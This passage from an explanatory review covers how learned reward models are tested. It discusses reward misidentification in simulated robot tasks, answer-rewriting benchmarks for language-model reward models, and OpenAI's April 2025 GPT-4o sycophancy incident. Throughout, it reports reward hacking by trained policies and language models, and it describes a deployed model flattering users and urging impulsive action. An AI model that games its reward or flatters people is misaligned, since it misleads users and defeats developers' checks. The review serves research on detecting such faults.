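A person still has to judge the result, and the most revealing situations can be the hardest to judge. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a train from a track with several people on it to a track with fewer. If the other track is always empty in the training data, a reward that counts deaths and a reward that forbids actively harming anyone agree on every case. The two rewards differ once there is one person on the other track, but two users may then disagree about the right choice, and a reward that matches one user's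 judgment will look faulty to the other.

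## One study that applied several checks to the same faulty rewards

Most experiments on learned rewards apply only one or two checks to their own set of rewards, so it is hard to know whether one check would have found a fault that another missed. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) applied held-out accuracy, retraining, saliency maps, EPIC and the removal of input features to rewards for the same few tasks. The rewards ranked more than 90 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, but policies trained on them did far worse than policies trained on the true reward.

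### Three tasks with a known answer

In the first task, a simulated arm with two joints must move its tip to a target. In the second, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon, and in the third it scratches an itch on a patient's arm. Each task's true reward is a formula. Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on it, then made the expert act at random between 0 and 100 per cent of the time to get runs of varying quality. The largest data set contained all 52,326 pairs of 324 such runs, and the true reward determined which run in each pair was better. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.

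Tien and colleagues knew the formula, so they could also sort the reward network's inputs into causal features and distractors. In the reaching task, for example, the gap between tip and target is causal, while the speed at which the joints turn is a distractor. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true reward. Each policy trained for a million steps, and the figures are averages over three seeds.

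| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy of learned reward | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success, trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward's score for the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

### Ruling out failed training

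The faults did not show up in held-out accuracy. In the reaching task, the policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. The learned reward had correctly ranked test runs with a folded arm below successful ones, but it scored the spinning arm above both.

The last two rows rule out failed training, because in every task the learned reward scored its own bad policy above the good one. Tien and colleagues also tested the running robot HalfCheetah, where the same comparison gave the opposite result. With the largest data set, the policy trained on the learned reward earned a true return of 1,237, against 3,447 for the good policy. But the learned reward scored its own policy at 191 and the good one at 816, so the training had failed and the reward was roughly right. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward being simple, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is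 one of the network's inputs. A developer without the true reward could make a similar comparison if she had good demonstrations to score.

### The spoon behind the patient's head

Saliency maps helped explain the failures. In the feeding task, the reward kept rising as the spoon moved from front to back, even after it had passed the mouth. The network had learned to use the signed distance instead of the absolute distance used in the true reward. Suppose positions in front of the mouth are negative and those behind it are positive. A spoon 5 centimetres in front then scores −5 by either rule, but a spoon 10 centimetres behind, which should score −10, gets +10 under the signed rule. In nearly all the runs in the data, the spoon approached from the front, where the two rules agree, so the test pairs could not be used to tell the rules apart.

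The map came from a run of the policy trained on the learned reward. A map of an ordinary feeding run would probably have looked normal, because the reward should rise as the spoon approaches from the front. The error is visible only in places where the reward's gradient should change sign but does not.

In the reaching task, the gradient for joint speed was small. But a second map, of how much each input varied during the run, showed that speed covered a huge range, so a slight bonus for speed added up to a large reward for spinning. The bonus came from a weak correlation between speed and true reward in the training data.

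Removing the distractors greatly improved the reaching policy, and the fewer that remained, the better it did. It did not fix the feeding policy, because there the network misused a causal feature, the gap between spoon and mouth. The true reward depends on that gap, so deleting the input would have removed information the network needed. The scratching policy also kept failing without distractors. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network had all the inputs needed to work this out but did not learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

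### EPIC verdicts that reversed

Tien and colleagues calculated EPIC distances between the learned and true rewards on two coverage distributions: the data used to learn the reward, and the data that policies produced while training on it. A smaller distance is better.

| Learned reward | Distance on reward-learning data | Distance on policy data |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
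| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Some causal features hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| All causal features visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |

On the reward-learning data, the larger network seemed better than the smaller one, and noisy labels seemed better than error-free ones. Both rankings reversed on the policy data. The larger network's learned reward closely followed the true reward on the reward-learning data (a Pearson distance of 0.210, or a correlation of 0.91) but was unrelated to it on the policy data (a distance of 0.707, or a correlation of zero).

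For the noisy labels, the EPIC comparison on the policy data was the correct one. The simulated rater sometimes preferred the worse run, with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model. In one experiment this made fewer than 3 per cent of the labels wrong, yet the policies did much worse. Held-out accuracy also failed to show the harm, since it was at least as high with noisy labels as with error-free ones. But the two EPIC differences are only about 0.03 each, so this reversal is weaker evidence than the one for network size.

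When Tien and colleagues hid some causal features of the feeding task from the reward network, including the food's location, EPIC correctly indicated on both distributions that the learned reward was faulty. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.3 per cent when no features were hidden. The 97.3 per cent figure is higher than the 60.3 per cent in the main comparison, probably because the network was larger. A reward that doesn't account for spilled food is wrong even on ordinary runs, which would explain why the reward-learning data were enough to expose the fault.

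In PointMaze, by contrast, Gleave and colleagues found that the distances of learned rewards varied by less than a factor of two across coverage distributions. None of those distributions came from a policy trained on the reward being tested. A tester who has trained such a policy and knows the true reward can measure the policy's true return instead of calculating EPIC.

Tien and colleagues suggest trying DARD instead, but this may not help. Wulfe and colleagues report that DARD is also sensitive to the coverage distribution, because the transitions it samples are close to that distribution.

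### Measuring how far the policy strays

Tien and colleagues also used a check that does not require the true reward. They trained a classifier to distinguish the reward-learning data from the policy's runs and used its outputs to estimate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In the feeding task, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward network saw all the causal features and 45.7 when some were hidden. Noisy labels raised it from 4.7 to 13.2. But in the reaching task with the largest data set, noisy labels lowered it from 7.4 to 6.7. A high value shows that the policy's runs differ from the data used to fit the reward, which is a reason to examine the policy's behaviour but not proof that the behaviour is bad.

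Tien and colleagues also tried subtracting this divergence from the reward during training, to keep the policy near familiar data. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the classifier as well. They also tried adding new comparisons, but this did not solve the problem either. In each of 50 rounds, they added ten runs of the latest policy to the data, labeled all the new pairs, and updated both the reward and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. Continued feedback had prevented lasting exploitation in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, but it evidently does not work everywhere.

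### What the design leaves open

Tien and colleagues chose tasks in which rewards learned from preferences go wrong, so their results do not show how often this happens. All the tasks were simulated, and the preferences came from a formula with added noise, not from people. People make different mistakes, and a person who saw the spoon go behind the patient's head would object immediately.

The researchers also knew the true reward and which features were causal, knowledge that EPIC and the removal of distractors depend on. Saliency maps don't require it, but someone has to recognise that a gradient is wrong. This is easier after watching the policy fail, and with a few dozen named inputs instead of camera images. Nobody tested whether a person could have found the signed distance from the maps alone.

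### A benchmark for reward confusion

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks called Confusing Minigrid, each with a deliberate spurious feature. "Offline" means the runs are collected before the reward is learned. In three tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. In most successful runs, the agent walks to the goal and stops, so calm water usually accompanies success, although the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal is usually in one place or a key is usually yellow during training, but not in the test.

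Their remedy, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), sorts runs from best to worst. It picks the run whose rank would most reduce the reward network's uncertainty, and the rater compares that run with a few already in the list. The new run's place then determines how it compares with all the others, so about five answers can settle its comparisons with 30 runs.

These are the average true returns over five seeds. The p-value is the probability that IMPEC would show an advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

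| Task | Spurious feature | Standard method | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Calm water | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | Calm water | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves in test | Goal position | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Go to a door | Door position | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |
| Fetch a key | Key colour | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |

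The evidence for IMPEC is modest, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Only one advantage is clear, and both methods failed at finding the door. Some seeds learn the intended goal and others the spurious one, with nothing in between, which the averages don't show. In a separate set of 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times. In the lava task, the standard method needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC, five times as many answers as IMPEC had used. IMPEC may also be sensitive to rater mistakes, since one wrong answer can misplace a run and produce many wrong comparisons.

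### Later tests and real robots

Later studies have tested individual findings in new settings, with broadly similar results. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2024) tested methods on inputs that were up to 95 per cent random noise. Standard methods did worse as the noise increased, so distractors can do harm even when they are uncorrelated with the true reward. However, the policy received the noise too, so the drop in performance was not all due to the learned reward. Networks that kept only their most useful input connections did better.

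Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested whether a learned reward relied on a spurious feature. A simulated robot was meant to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. A standard reward ranked 98.0 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but only 54.0 per cent after the experimenters swapped the colours. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent. The image result is more informative, because a reward that had merely learned nothing about size would score about 50 per cent, whereas this one usually favoured the red cube.

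More comparisons barely helped the standard methods. Hwang and colleagues had more success when they added the rater's reason ("the cube is larger") and trained the network to base its preference on the part of its internal representation that matched the reason. Accuracy after the colour swap was 82.0 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent for a standard reward trained on the same two tasks. The reasons, like the preferences, were synthetic, and people may give vaguer or less reliable ones.

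Experiments with real robots and human judgements address the main gap in Tien and colleagues' design. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three general-purpose reward models with people's rankings of robot videos. The models agreed with people on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent for using tools. In one video, a robot lifted a lid as instructed but knocked the lid into a bowl it was supposed to avoid, and all three models still gave high rewards. Accuracy did reveal a problem here, perhaps because the test videos included kinds of failure that are scarce in the models' training data.

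Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) then trained real robots on learned rewards in *The Right Kind of Wrong*. One robot's success rate at stacking cups fell from 45 per cent to 5 per cent after training on an existing reward model. The model had predicted that the task was about half complete before any cup moved, because it responded to cups already stacked in the scene. Adapting the model with examples of failure raised average success over three tasks from 40 per cent to between 60 and 73 per cent, depending on the source of the examples. People also supplied a success label for each training run, so these results do not depend on the learned reward alone.

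Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then checked whether a reward's agreement with human scores on 250 recorded runs could have predicted the outcomes of training. Over 15 combinations of reward and task, the trained robot's success had a correlation of 0.40 with agreement on how to rank the runs and 0.24 with agreement on which runs succeeded. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Only the original reward for cup stacking did badly both on the recorded runs and in training. Agreement with people could have ruled out that reward, but it could not have identified the best of the others.

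## Rewriting answers to test language-model reward models

Hwang and colleagues tested for a spurious feature by swapping the colours of two cubes. A language-model reward model scores text, so the tester instead changes one attribute of an answer, such as its length, format, tone or agreement with the user, and keeps the content the same. The tester then compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. Scoring takes seconds, but it is hard to change only one attribute.

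### Edits that should and should not change the score

A good reward model should give nearly the same score to an answer, a paraphrase of it, and a copy with empty padding added. It should give a clearly lower score if the tester replaces a correct date with a wrong one or deletes a necessary step from a proof. Testing needs both harmless and harmful edits, because a reward model that scored every answer 5 would pass all the tests with harmless edits, and one that marked down any altered text would pass all the tests with harmful ones.

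For many edits, how the reward should change depends on the prompt. Numbered points make a recipe easier to follow, but they would be out of place in a letter of condolence. For such edits, the tester needs people to judge the edited pairs.

Potential shaping changes the scores of two complete answers to the same prompt by the same amount, so it cannot explain a difference between those scores. When an edit also changes the prompt, all the scores may shift harmlessly, so the tester should check whether the reward model still ranks the answers in the same order.

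### Rewording both answers

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench and applied 28 edits that should not affect which answer is better. Some edits follow a fixed template, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors or a translation into Spanish and back. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. Wu and colleagues usually edited both answers in the same way, since added quotation marks might justify a lower score but not a reversed ranking.

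Ten of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench all became less accurate after the edits, in many cases falling below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The model that had been the most accurate of its type lost its lead on 18 of the 28 edits.

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, formatting alone identifies the correct solution, which always puts its final answer in a box, while the incorrect one always puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one reward model fell from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. The swap must therefore have changed which solution the model scored higher on at least a fifth of the problems. Any test on the unedited pairs would have counted its original scores on those problems as evidence of mathematical ability.

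Some drops are less worrying than others. Some edits are deliberately misleading, such as marking every line of the correct program with the comment "bad" and every line of the incorrect one with "good". A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand, so some may have changed the meaning.

### Style against substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combined harmless and harmful edits. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct and an incorrect answer, so a reward model could not succeed by recognising a stronger writer. GPT-4o then produced three versions of each answer: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings and other formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

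In one example, a reward model scored three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The correct description received 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the description wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

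Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models on conversation, mathematics, code and safety. These are the accuracies of four of them, in per cent.

| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
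| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the best overall average, yet it did worse than guessing when the wrong answer was more elaborate. On mathematics, its accuracy in those cases was 28.4 per cent. SOLAR scored highest in the last column but was less accurate when the correct answer was the elaborate one, so it apparently has the opposite bias. A developer who selected reward models by the last column alone could end up with one that penalises detail.

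The concise and detailed answers also differ in more than style. In the conversation tasks, the concise correct answers averaged 40 tokens (words or word fragments) and the detailed incorrect ones 406. A reader might reasonably value some of the additional information despite one error. This objection is weaker in mathematics, where length has no bearing on whether the final answer is correct.

### Why RATE rewrites twice

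Language models can easily edit thousands of answers, but they rarely change only what the tester asked for. GPT-4o, for instance, also corrects spelling mistakes when asked to change something else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for such side effects in *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) by having the language model rewrite each answer twice.

Suppose a reward model gives a long answer a score of 2.0. A language model shortens the answer, and the short version scores 1.5, so the naive estimate of the effect of length is 0.5. The language model then lengthens the short version again, and the result scores 1.7. The two long versions have about the same length, so length cannot explain the 0.3 gap between their scores. Perhaps the original had a friendly greeting that the first rewrite removed and the second did not restore. Both rewritten versions lack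 the greeting, so the difference between their scores, 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2, is a better estimate of the effect of length.

In general, let S(y) be the shortened version of an answer y, L(y) the lengthened version and R the reward. The estimated effect of length is the average of

R(L(S(y))) − R(S(y)) for answers that were originally long, and

R(L(y)) − R(S(L(y))) for answers that were originally short.

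Reber and colleagues proved that these averages approach the true effect under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on its direction, and they must add to or subtract from the score independently of the attribute being tested. The method needs many answers because the side effects cancel only on average.

Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method by estimating how starting with a vowel affects a film review's reward. They could be confident that the right answer was zero. They added typing errors to the reviews that started with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. One review with errors scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the errors. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly attribute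 a 2-point drop to the vowel, whereas comparing the two rewrites correctly gives 0. Over the whole data set, the error of the single-rewrite estimate grew as they added more typing errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than those found by comparing the long and short answers in existing data sets. The longer answers in such data may also be better, so they conclude that the reported preference for length may be mainly an artefact of those comparisons. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several of an earlier model's biases, including one towards length. The improvement was smaller than it had seemed, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

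Rewriting twice does not correct for side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose that lengthening tends to introduce factual errors that lower the reward by 0.4 points, while shortening does not. The 1.7 in the example would then be 0.4 too low, and the true effect of length would be 0.6 instead of 0.2. A tester can look for such side effects by reading a sample of the rewritten pairs, but Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for a perfect rewrite.

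### Comparing reward models and model judges with people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the double-rewrite method to exaggerate five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature they made 100 pairs and had three people judge every pair. They then tested four reward models trained on the same public collection of preferences, and three *model judges*, which are general-purpose language models that developers use in place of human raters to choose the better of two answers. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

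Comparing the reward models with human judgements changed which preferences looked like faults. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but people usually did too, and models and people disagreed on only about 15 per cent of pairs. The models preferred the longer version less often, in 60.1 per cent of pairs, but this preference conflicted with people's choices more often. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority of raters more than half the time.

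The model judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, whereas people chose it in about 50 per cent and the reward models at a rate close to that. With 100 pairs, the gap of 25 points or more between the model judges and people is too large to be sampling error. A developer who uses a model judge to check for flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025, may therefore get a favourable verdict on a flattering system.

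Equal rates do not guarantee agreement, since people and a reward model could each prefer the flattering version in 50 pairs out of 100 without choosing the same 50. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also counted disagreements pair by pair. That count is less reliable when people are undecided about a pair, because the majority of three raters is then little better than a coin toss, and even a perfect judge would often disagree with it.

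Language models used as judges are also sensitive to harmless edits. Three of the ten reward models in *reWordBench* were language models that compared two answers and picked the better one, and they lost about as much accuracy as the others. Such judges can also be tested by swapping the order of the two answers, which should not affect their choice. Fein and colleagues found that answer order influenced even high-quality reward models.

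A model judge or rewriter may share the biases of the reward model under test. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, and found systematic differences in the values they favoured. The differences persisted when the experimenters trained their own reward models with the same preference data. If a rewriter comes from the same family as the reward model, it may lengthen a text by adding words that both models favour. Double rewriting would then attribute the effect of those words to length. Repeating the test with a rewriter from another family would help to reveal this, although two families trained on similar text may still share biases.

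### Searching without a list of suspects

The experiments described so far test features that someone already suspected. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had a language model propose possible biases in words and refine its proposals over several rounds. This recovered known biases and found new ones. For example, the reward model Skywork-V2-8B often favoured answers with redundant spaces or invented content. Few testers would have thought to check for redundant spaces. The paper also gives evidence that improving the best proposals from round to round works better than generating many at once and keeping the best.

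He and colleagues, whose *RewardExplainer* tests explanations by adding and removing a behaviour, applied their method to 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They arrived at six suspected biases:

- padding that repeats the same content
- formal or prestigious wording
- repeating details from the user's question
- mentioning related topics that nobody asked about
- more assertive wording
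- precise statements of uncertainty.

In their illustration, the plain answer is that a user can expect about 70 per cent accuracy from a program. The version with precise uncertainty adds 80 to 90 per cent confidence in that estimate. This edit changes the style but also adds a claim that the prompt does not support. Scoring the edited answer higher would still be a fault, but it would not show whether the reward model rewards numbers, caveats or apparent expertise.

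Testing each explanation by both adding and removing the proposed behaviour rules out many explanations that would pass only one of the tests. For one of the trained explainers, adding the behaviour raised the score in 65 per cent of cases and removing it lowered the score in 59 per cent, but both happened in only 48 per cent.

Even an open-ended search can miss biases. GPT-5.5 helped He and colleagues decide which behaviours counted as biases, so a preference for something GPT-5.5 classes as good writing might not have reached the final list. The 50 pairs can also reveal only features that differ between the two answers. *UNMASK*, which searches labelled answers without using a reward model, avoids relying on a language model's suggestions by counting structural features such as list items and formatting marks, but it can find only features that its rules can count.

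An adversarial search looks for a bad answer with a high score, without first naming a feature. The program starts from an answer known to be wrong, tries many small changes, keeps the ones that raise the score and repeats the process. It must also check that the answer is still wrong. If the result outscores a correct answer, the reward model has a fault, even if no one understands the cause. When answers are very short, the program can try every possible one. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* used a method that scores every token in the vocabulary as a complete answer and examines the highest and lowest scores.

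The edits in *reWordBench* were not aimed at any particular reward model, and Wu and colleagues expect that targeted edits would do more damage. But searching for targeted edits may produce gibberish that no language model would write. The tester can penalize improbable text, as with the imaginary runs in ReQueST. A large penalty keeps the examples realistic, but the search may then miss an answer that is improbable now and becomes common after training.

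### Training on edited answers

Developers can also train the reward model on edited pairs. They then have to test it on kinds of edits that were not in the training data, to show that it has not just memorised the training edits.

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer y and its paraphrase y′. If s is the human rating, the training minimises

(R(y) − s)² + 10 × (R(y) − R(y′))².

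They used no other kind of edit in training. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Those for edited answers are averages over all the edits in *reWordBench*.

| Type of prompt | Unedited, standard training | Unedited, paraphrase training | Edited, standard training | Edited, paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
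| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The improvement carried over to edits other than paraphrasing. On chat prompts, the loss of accuracy from these edits fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. However, part of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the unedited answers, and on safety prompts the new reward model was less accurate both with and without edits. The loss of accuracy from edits is therefore a poor measure of success unless a developer also looks at accuracy on the edited answers.

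*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that does not require anyone to name the spurious features. A language model lists what makes an answer to the prompt good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these respects, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher.

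An accurate answer may also be longer than an inaccurate one, so these pairs alone could teach the reward model to value length. Crome therefore attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Two answers about exercise are equally useless to someone who asked for the capital of France, however much they differ in length. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the training minimises

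−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)).

The average loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so any reward for length alone increases it. A reward model could in principle learn to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant and still reward it otherwise, which would defeat the purpose.

The experiments suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. One base model scored 81.2 per cent on RewardBench with standard training and 87.8 per cent with Crome. Crome also did better than the competing methods on 21 of 23 edits from *reWordBench*, none of which it had seen in training. But its accuracy still fell by 19.8 per cent, in relative terms, when answers were edited, compared with 21.5 per cent for an earlier method that also added artificial training pairs. Most of Crome's advantage over that method on edited text therefore seems to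 come from ranking answers better in general.

Training against named biases has a clearer effect on those biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was the worse one. The reward model's disagreement with people, averaged over the same five features, fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. This result does not show that the training also reduces bias toward other features.

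In a similar experiment, He and colleagues inserted six suspected biases into the worse answers of existing pairs and trained three reward models on the result. As a control, they trained copies of the models on an equal number of ordinary pairs. On RewardHackBench, a test of exploitable weaknesses, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2 to 76.2 per cent with ordinary pairs and to 78.7 per cent with targeted ones, so about 70 per cent of the improvement required no knowledge of the biases. On JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias, its score rose from 69.0 to 70.1 per cent with ordinary pairs and to 74.5 per cent with targeted ones, so most of the gain came from targeting the biases.

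### Whether the bias appears in the trained language model

Reber and colleagues note that a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute does not by itself show how a language model trained with that reward model will behave. A bias too small to affect most rankings can still become important in training. Suppose a phrase adds 0.1 to the score, appears in 1 per cent of answers and is unrelated to anything else that affects the score. The phrase would reverse a ranking only if the two answers were within 0.1 points of each other. Yet its frequency would rise to 17 per cent at an optimisation strength of β = 30, and to 60 per cent at β = 50, under the formula for idealised training that Dandapanthula and colleagues analysed. The language model may also learn to use the phrase several times in each answer.

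A short training run can miss such a bias because the language model may not have started exploiting it yet. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied language models trained on rewards with known biases. Exploitation started as early as step 68 for one bias and as late as step 478 for another. It tended to start later when the biased behaviour was less closely associated with completing the task, because the model needed more exploration to discover that the behaviour was rewarded.

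A few studies have checked whether a bias found in a reward model by editing answers also appears in language models trained with it. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models that differed only in their preference data, and the language models trained with them. The reward models that were better at rejecting elaborate wrong answers in conversation produced language models whose ratings depended less on style. Four cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the trend is what one would expect if the bias passes from reward model to language model.

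*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a preference for the word "AI" with 1,000 pairs of similar answers. The reward model's scores averaged 5.84 for answers with the word and 5.23 for answers without it, and the answer with the word scored higher in 76.9 per cent of pairs. The paper also tested a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer depends on how much training has raised the answer's probability. This reward was higher for the answer with "AI" in 74.4 per cent of pairs. The trained language model had therefore acquired the preference, although the test does not measure how often the word appears in answers the model generates itself.

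Removing a bias from the reward can also create a different problem in the language model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained four copies at each setting. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on the open-ended factual questions in TriviaQA fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Confidence and accuracy did not change without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. This is probably because expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice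 results would have concluded that the correction worked.

A further experiment by Lamparth and colleagues shows that a test on fixed answers can mislead. They applied an existing length correction to five reward models. Across answers to many prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. Comparisons within a prompt are the ones that matter when a language model learns which answer to give.

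Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The outcome also depends on which language model developers train. Suppose the corrected reward still favours confidence. Training on it may improve a language model that is confident mainly when it is right, but may worsen one that is confident mainly when it is wrong. The reward model's scores on the fixed answers are the same in both cases.

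Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend using the corrected reward with at least two different language models, either to train them or to choose the best of several answers, and measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers. Even then, the pressure may have moved to a feature that nobody measured.

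## Faults found in released systems

Some reward faults have reached the public because nobody tested for them or because the tests gave no clear warning. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several faults, including some that Anthropic caught during training. These accounts describe the checks the developers ran, so a reader can consider which other check would have revealed each fault, although the right test is easier to pick once the fault is known.

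### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began returning everyone to an earlier version.

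OpenAI trains these models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changing the weights on reward signals can reverse a ranking even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the feedback signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the feedback signal has a weight of 0.4, the candid answer leads by 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, but at a weight of 0.6 it trails by 0.2. Testing the primary signal alone would not reveal the fault, and the feedback signal might predict users' clicks perfectly. A tester would have to score candid and flattering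 versions of the same answer with the combined reward, at the weights planned for training.

OpenAI's own checks before the launch all examined the finished model.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including those of behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but no explicit warning about flattery |
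| Evaluation of flattery | None |

The user trial could not provide independent evidence about flattery. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage, and it had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. If users tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in the trial for the same reason it did well in training. OpenAI launched the update because users responded positively, despite the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

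This fault was visible in ordinary conversations, unlike one that appears only when the environment changes, such as when someone locks a door. A simple test of the finished model, such as asking for its opinion of a bad business plan, would probably have revealed it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not included their work in its pre-launch checks.

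Paired edits of answers could have revealed the fault even before training, but only if the results were judged by something other than people's preferences. People in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the flattering answer about half the time, so a reward that often favoured flattery could have seemed to match those preferences. OpenAI had another standard in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages flattery.

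OpenAI knows what it changed and how the tests turned out, but it is less certain of the cause. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer post later that week, it gave an "early assessment" that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had made flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

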